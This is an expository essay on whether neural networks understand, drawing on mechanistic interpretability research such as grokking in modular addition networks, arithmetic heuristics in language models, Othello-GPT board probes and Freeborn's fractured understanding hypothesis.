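Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up its replies in a table. The table contains every sensible conversation up to some maximum length, and programmers have chosen a suitable reply for each point in each one. The machine finds the conversation so far and prints the next reply. It would still answer well if a question were reworded, because the reworded question has its own entry. Yet the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the table, and the machine only searches it. If Block is right that such a machine has no intelligence, then understanding depends on how a machine produces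 its answers, not only on how good and robust they are.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues against the sceptical view that language models are rough real-world versions of a machine that looks up its replies in a table of possible conversations. One reply to the sceptic is that nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if only one sequence in a trillion trillion made sense, the table would be far too big. A smaller table would have no reply to any conversation missing from it.

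This reply doesn't refute Block's point about the nature of understanding, because he needed only a conceivable machine. But the reply limits what his example shows about real systems. In a large domain, a real machine that handles new inputs well can't be looking up whole answers, though it may still be using shortcuts.

The table is easy to build in a small domain such as modular addition, which is addition on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after 9 is 2, because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. On a clock with 113 hours, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, and a table of all the answers would fit on any computer. No test of its answers could distinguish this table from a machine that adds, so a tester would have to look inside.

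### How a network learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add on the 113-hour clock. They gave it about 3,800 questions with their answers, 30% of all the possible questions, and kept the rest for testing. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information that 6 comes after 5. By the end of training, it answered nearly all the held-out questions correctly.

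The researchers then worked out the method it had learned. On a twelve-hour clock, the method would go as follows:

1. Turn each number into an angle. One hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. Combine the angles, using formulas from school trigonometry such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. The total is 420°, which is the same position as 60°. The remainder needs no separate step, because a full turn leads back to the start.
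3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is zero, which happens for the answer 2.

With only one clock, the wrong answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, nearly as much as the right answer. The network therefore runs several clocks at different speeds and adds up their scores. The table shows the scores for 9 + 5 with a second clock that turns 150° for each hour.

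| Possible answer | First clock (30° per hour) | Second clock (150° per hour) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now scores twice as much as its closest rival. The real network used five clocks, and its score for a possible answer *c* to the question *a* + *b* was approximately

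score(*c*) = Σ *α*ₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where *αₖ* is the weight of each clock. If all five had a weight of 1, the right answer would score 5 and the answers next to it about −2.

This formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. But a formula can fit a network's output without describing how the network works, so Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the network's computation. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, but performance slightly improved when they removed all the others instead.

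Freeborn trained a similar network and found the same kind of structure in its scores. He considers this an especially clear case of understanding as he defines it, because a compact internal model tracks the sum without storing the cases. He adds that the network shows no sign of understanding arithmetic beyond this task.

### A general method behind wrong answers

The network took time to learn this method. It soon answered every training question correctly, but its accuracy on held-out questions stayed low until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Then it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking".

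From the outside, the network seems to switch suddenly from memorising to adding. Nanda and colleagues looked for earlier signs by testing it throughout training, both with only the five key frequencies left in place and with only those removed. They found that the network first memorised the training answers, then gradually formed the general method alongside them. In a third phase, a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on new questions jumped only in this last phase, after the general method had formed. Until then, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), "noise" from the memorised answers severely hampered the general method.

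For part of its training, then, the network had a method for answering new questions but still failed on them. Millière and Rathkopf's suggestion that interference can hide an ability is correct in this case, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on the network's answers. Early in training, the network failed just as badly and had no general method. Nobody could have distinguished these two stages from the test scores alone.

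Without the penalty on large weights, the network never progressed beyond memorising. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that networks trained on this same task under different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms. Finding the clock method in one network is therefore weak evidence that another network that gives the same answers uses it.

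### How language models add

Arithmetic is a small part of the text that language models learn from, and they seem to handle it less tidily. In 2025, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked inside several models and found, as Freeborn recounts, a "bag of heuristics" rather than a memorised table or a general procedure. Some neurons, for example, respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range.

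Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers at Anthropic traced the calculation of 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5. One mechanism estimated the sum at about 92. Another computed that it ends in 5, and a third that it ends in 95. Combining these results gave the correct answer, 95.

Partial methods like these can fail in ways that a general procedure would not. Suppose a model had only the estimate and the last digit, and chose the number ending in 5 that was closest to its estimate. With an estimate of 92 it would answer 95, but with an estimate of 89 it would answer 85. It would add correctly as long as its estimates were good enough, so testing it on easy sums would not reveal the problem.

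The way language models add partly resembles the small network's method. Beckmann and Queloz cite several studies in which language models also combined calculations at different frequencies, and finding the last digit of a sum is itself addition on a ten-hour clock. The main difference is that every clock in the small network contributes to every question in the same way, whereas a heuristic tied to a range of numbers helps with only some sums.

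These heuristics are also better than most shortcuts. A hospital's metal token has nothing to do with pneumonia, but 36 + 59 really does end in 5 because 6 + 9 does, and that remains true under any shift in the data. A model that relies on such facts has learned something about addition, even if it hasn't learned a procedure that works for every sum. (These studies covered models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may add differently.)

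### Fractured understanding

Freeborn thinks this mixture is typical. According to his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, deep networks often understand real regularities, but their understanding tends to consist of local pieces, without a small set of principles to unite them. The networks also usually compute with quantities that are not the natural ones for describing their subject.

One of his case studies illustrates the point about natural quantities. He trained two systems on a small set of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first learned to predict the planet's position in the sky from the date, in effect by drawing one smooth curve for each of two coordinates. It matched the recorded positions and interpolated between them. It captured some real patterns, including the loops that Mars seems to make when the Earth overtakes it, but nothing in it corresponded to an orbit around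 the Sun.

The second system could adjust only a few numbers that describe an elliptical orbit, and fixed rules converted these into positions in the sky. It learned a period of 687.05 days, compared with the true 687. It also learned an eccentricity, or departure from a circle, of 0.096, compared with a modern value of about 0.093. This system produced the loops as a consequence of how Mars and the Earth move.

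The second system did better largely because Freeborn had built Kepler's ideas into it, so it did not have to learn that orbits are ellipses. He acknowledges that it is debatable how much of the understanding belongs to the network. The first system had few observations to learn from, so its limits are weak evidence about deep learning in general. Still, the comparison shows that two systems can both predict where a planet will appear when only one of them represents the orbit that explains its position.

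A fractured system is also harder to test. Freeborn draws on the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part gives no support to the others. A table of sums is monstrous in this sense, because checking the entry for 9 + 5 gives no evidence about the entry for 8 + 5. If one mechanism handles every sum, a few hundred correct answers are good evidence about the rest. In a fractured system, each correct answer is mainly evidence about similar cases, so a tester has to sample every kind of case that a different mechanism might handle.

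In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn explains why patchworks should be common. Large networks can fit the same data in many ways, most of them piecemeal. Training makes small local improvements, so it tends to reach a piecemeal solution first. Once that solution fits the data, the basic training objective doesn't reward reorganising it. He therefore expects unified understanding mainly when something pushes the network towards simpler solutions and the subject has a simple regularity. Adding parameters won't be enough by itself, because it can just produce a larger patchwork.

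The modular addition experiments support this explanation, because networks trained without the penalty on large weights never found the general method. The comparison with language models is weaker evidence, as they differ from the small network in size, training data and how they receive numbers, as well as in the pressure towards simplicity.

The claim that fracture is typical has less support. In three of Freeborn's four case studies, the network found a fairly unified structure, and most of his evidence for fracture comes from other people's research on shortcuts and arithmetic. He also argues that networks are prone to fracture because they build their output from many flat pieces, so a small change can move an input from one piece to another. But the network that learned modular addition used the same non-linear step that creates these pieces, and it was right almost everywhere. Building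 a function this way therefore allows fracture but doesn't make it likely.

Freeborn also points out that much human understanding is piecemeal. A physicist who catches a ball doesn't solve Newton's equations, and would probably miss a ball thrown on the Moon. If fractured understanding still counts as understanding in people, finding it in a network is not a reason to conclude that the network understands nothing.

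### The same picture from different networks

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues proposed a related idea in 2025, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They compared small networks that each produce a single picture. People had bred some of these networks through open-ended selection, and standard training had produced others that generated the same pictures. Internally, the bred networks tended to represent meaningful parts of a picture separately, while the trained ones split the same information into fragments and mixed them together.

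Looking inside could matter because two networks can draw the same face in different ways. Suppose one draws both eyes with a single shared component, and the other uses a separate, unrelated mechanism for each. Comparing the pictures could not reveal this difference. But if someone adjusted the shared component to make the eyes larger, both would grow together, whereas a similar adjustment to the second network might enlarge one eye and distort the mouth.

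As Freeborn describes the hypothesis, such fragments make a network less robust and harder to adapt. The hypothesis challenges behavioural tests more strongly than Block's machine does, because it concerns networks that ordinary training produces. But a network that draws one picture never has to handle new inputs. In a network that does, at least some differences in organisation should eventually affect the output, and a well-chosen shift in the inputs or further training could reveal them. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to test how a model adapts as well as to look inside it.

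### Signs of understanding inside language models

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections. They distinguish three levels, and each has its own kind of internal evidence:

- In conceptual understanding, the model connects different descriptions of the same thing.
- In what they call state-of-the-world understanding, it connects things into facts and keeps track of how those facts change.
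- In principled understanding, it finds a rule that connects many facts. Their main example is the network that learned modular addition.

Their example of the first level comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, where researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity that appeared when the Golden Gate Bridge was mentioned in different languages or shown in pictures. The pattern reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore responded to the model's input and also affected its output.

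For the second level, they use a network called Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, each move can flip several of the opponent's discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network only to predict the next move from such lists, without giving it a board or the rules. Nearly all the moves it predicted were legal, even when the researchers left every game with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, out of its training.

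To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they trained a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts some fact from a network's internal activity. It identified the state of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%. They then altered the internal activity so that the probe's output matched a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on that board. Freeborn notes that this worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, which the network can't have memorised.

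Even so, the network didn't always depend on its representation of the board. When few empty squares were left, it seemed to rely more on simpler rules. Beckmann and Queloz think language models generally work this way, with a "motley mix" of memorised text, shallow heuristics and general methods operating in parallel and contributing to the same answer.

For example, researchers found a mechanism in language models that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but other mechanisms, which respond to whether the statements sound plausible, can outweigh it. The models were therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than one about apples being fruits. A tester who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that the models could not follow the form at all.

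People also combine reasoning with gut reactions, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can notice and override a misleading heuristic, and that they look for a few principles that explain many things. They think language models mostly lack this kind of control, so a model that contains a general method can't be trusted to use it. Finding a good mechanism inside a model therefore shows that the model can solve a problem in the right way, but researchers still have to check whether that mechanism produces the answer in the cases that matter.

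### The actually smart Hans problem

The horse Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to a simple human signal. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, worries that a network might instead succeed by tracking a real feature of the world for which people have no concept. Scientists could then use the network to predict a phenomenon accurately without understanding why the predictions were right.

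Some networks have found scientifically meaningful quantities by themselves. In one study that Boge discusses, a network called SciNet learned to predict a swinging pendulum's position from its earlier positions, passing the information through only three internal units. One unit came to track how strongly the pendulum was damped, and another tracked the spring constant, which affects how fast it swings. The third was barely active. In a second study, researchers trained a network to recognise simulated particle collisions that involved a hypothetical new particle. When they removed the information about the particle's mass from the data, the network did no better than chance in one of the two cases they simulated. It must have been working out something equivalent to the mass, which nobody had given it directly.

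The SciNet researchers could identify the two active units because they already knew which quantities describe a pendulum and could compare the units with them. In a field where nobody knew the right quantities, the units' values would be unexplained. Boge thinks this could easily happen in physics, where concepts such as spin took a long exchange between theory and experiment to develop.

He presents this as a possibility, and both of his main examples involve quantities that physicists already knew. But the problem affects how researchers should interpret a failed search. If they look inside a successful network and find nothing they recognise, the network may be relying on a shortcut, a real feature without a name, or an artefact of the kind Buckner describes, which predicts well but corresponds to nothing in the subject. Testing the network on data from new instruments or laboratories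 would help, since shortcuts and artefacts often depend on how researchers collected the data.

### Unused information and misleading tools

A probe can find information that a network never uses. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to a climate model that has no variable for jet streams, the narrow bands of fast wind high in the atmosphere. Someone with the right background knowledge could still detect jet streams in the model's output, but nobody would say that the model understands them. According to Freeborn, the probe of Othello-GPT shows that information about the board is present, but only the intervention shows that the network uses it to choose moves.

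A search can also fail because the researchers look for the wrong thing. At first, the simplest type of probe, which can only take a weighted sum of a network's activity, was inaccurate on Othello-GPT. This suggested that any representation of the board was complicated. The researchers had asked whether each square was black or white. A later team, led by Neel Nanda, asked instead whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the same type of probe worked almost perfectly, which showed that the network's representation was simple after all.

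*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a similar mistake about modular multiplication. Earlier researchers had used the mathematical tool that worked for addition to analyse networks that multiply. They found activity at every frequency, so multiplication seemed to need a different and less intelligible method. A tool suited to multiplication revealed a simple structure, because the network converts multiplication into addition.

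Arithmetic on a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, shows how a tidy method can look messy. Every number on the clock except zero is the remainder when a power of 3 is divided by 7: the powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Two of these numbers can therefore be multiplied by adding their exponents. For 6 times 4, the exponents are 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The remainders repeat after six powers, so an exponent of 7 is equivalent to 1, and the answer is 3¹ = 3. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 24 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. A researcher who didn't think of arranging the numbers by exponent could easily miss the pattern.

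Tools can also make a network look more orderly than it is. The Anthropic team found the Golden Gate Bridge pattern with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activity by combining a few patterns from a very large set. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers still debate whether these patterns are the model's own. Some may be statistical accidents, and people may mislabel a pattern when they judge it from examples. One study found that sparse autoencoders produce seemingly interpretable patterns even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Interventions like the one with the bridge partly guard against these errors by testing whether changing a pattern has the effect one would expect from its label.

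### What counts as a sign of understanding?

Researchers can agree about a mechanism and still disagree about whether it amounts to understanding. Beckmann and Queloz treat the bridge pattern as working like a human concept. Boge considers similar evidence from a network that generates pictures of rooms and buildings. Switching off certain units removed the trees from its pictures, so those units did part of what a concept of trees does for people. But other units produced meaningless greyish smudges, and the researchers improved the pictures by switching those off too. Boge thinks that someone with a concept of a bedroom would never connect it with smudges. He concludes that such networks have only "proxies", which function like concepts in some tasks but fail in others.

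This disagreement is partly about what a concept must be able to do. Boge requires concepts to combine freely with others and to work across many tasks, whereas Beckmann and Queloz require only a pattern that unites many descriptions of one thing and affects what the model does. More experiments could show how widely a particular pattern works, but not how widely it must work to count as a concept.

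Other accounts would make the mechanism irrelevant. Bender and Koller's objection to language models is about how the models learned, so nothing researchers find inside one could answer it. But such findings matter a great deal under Freeborn's definition, because its first two conditions are about what the system contains.
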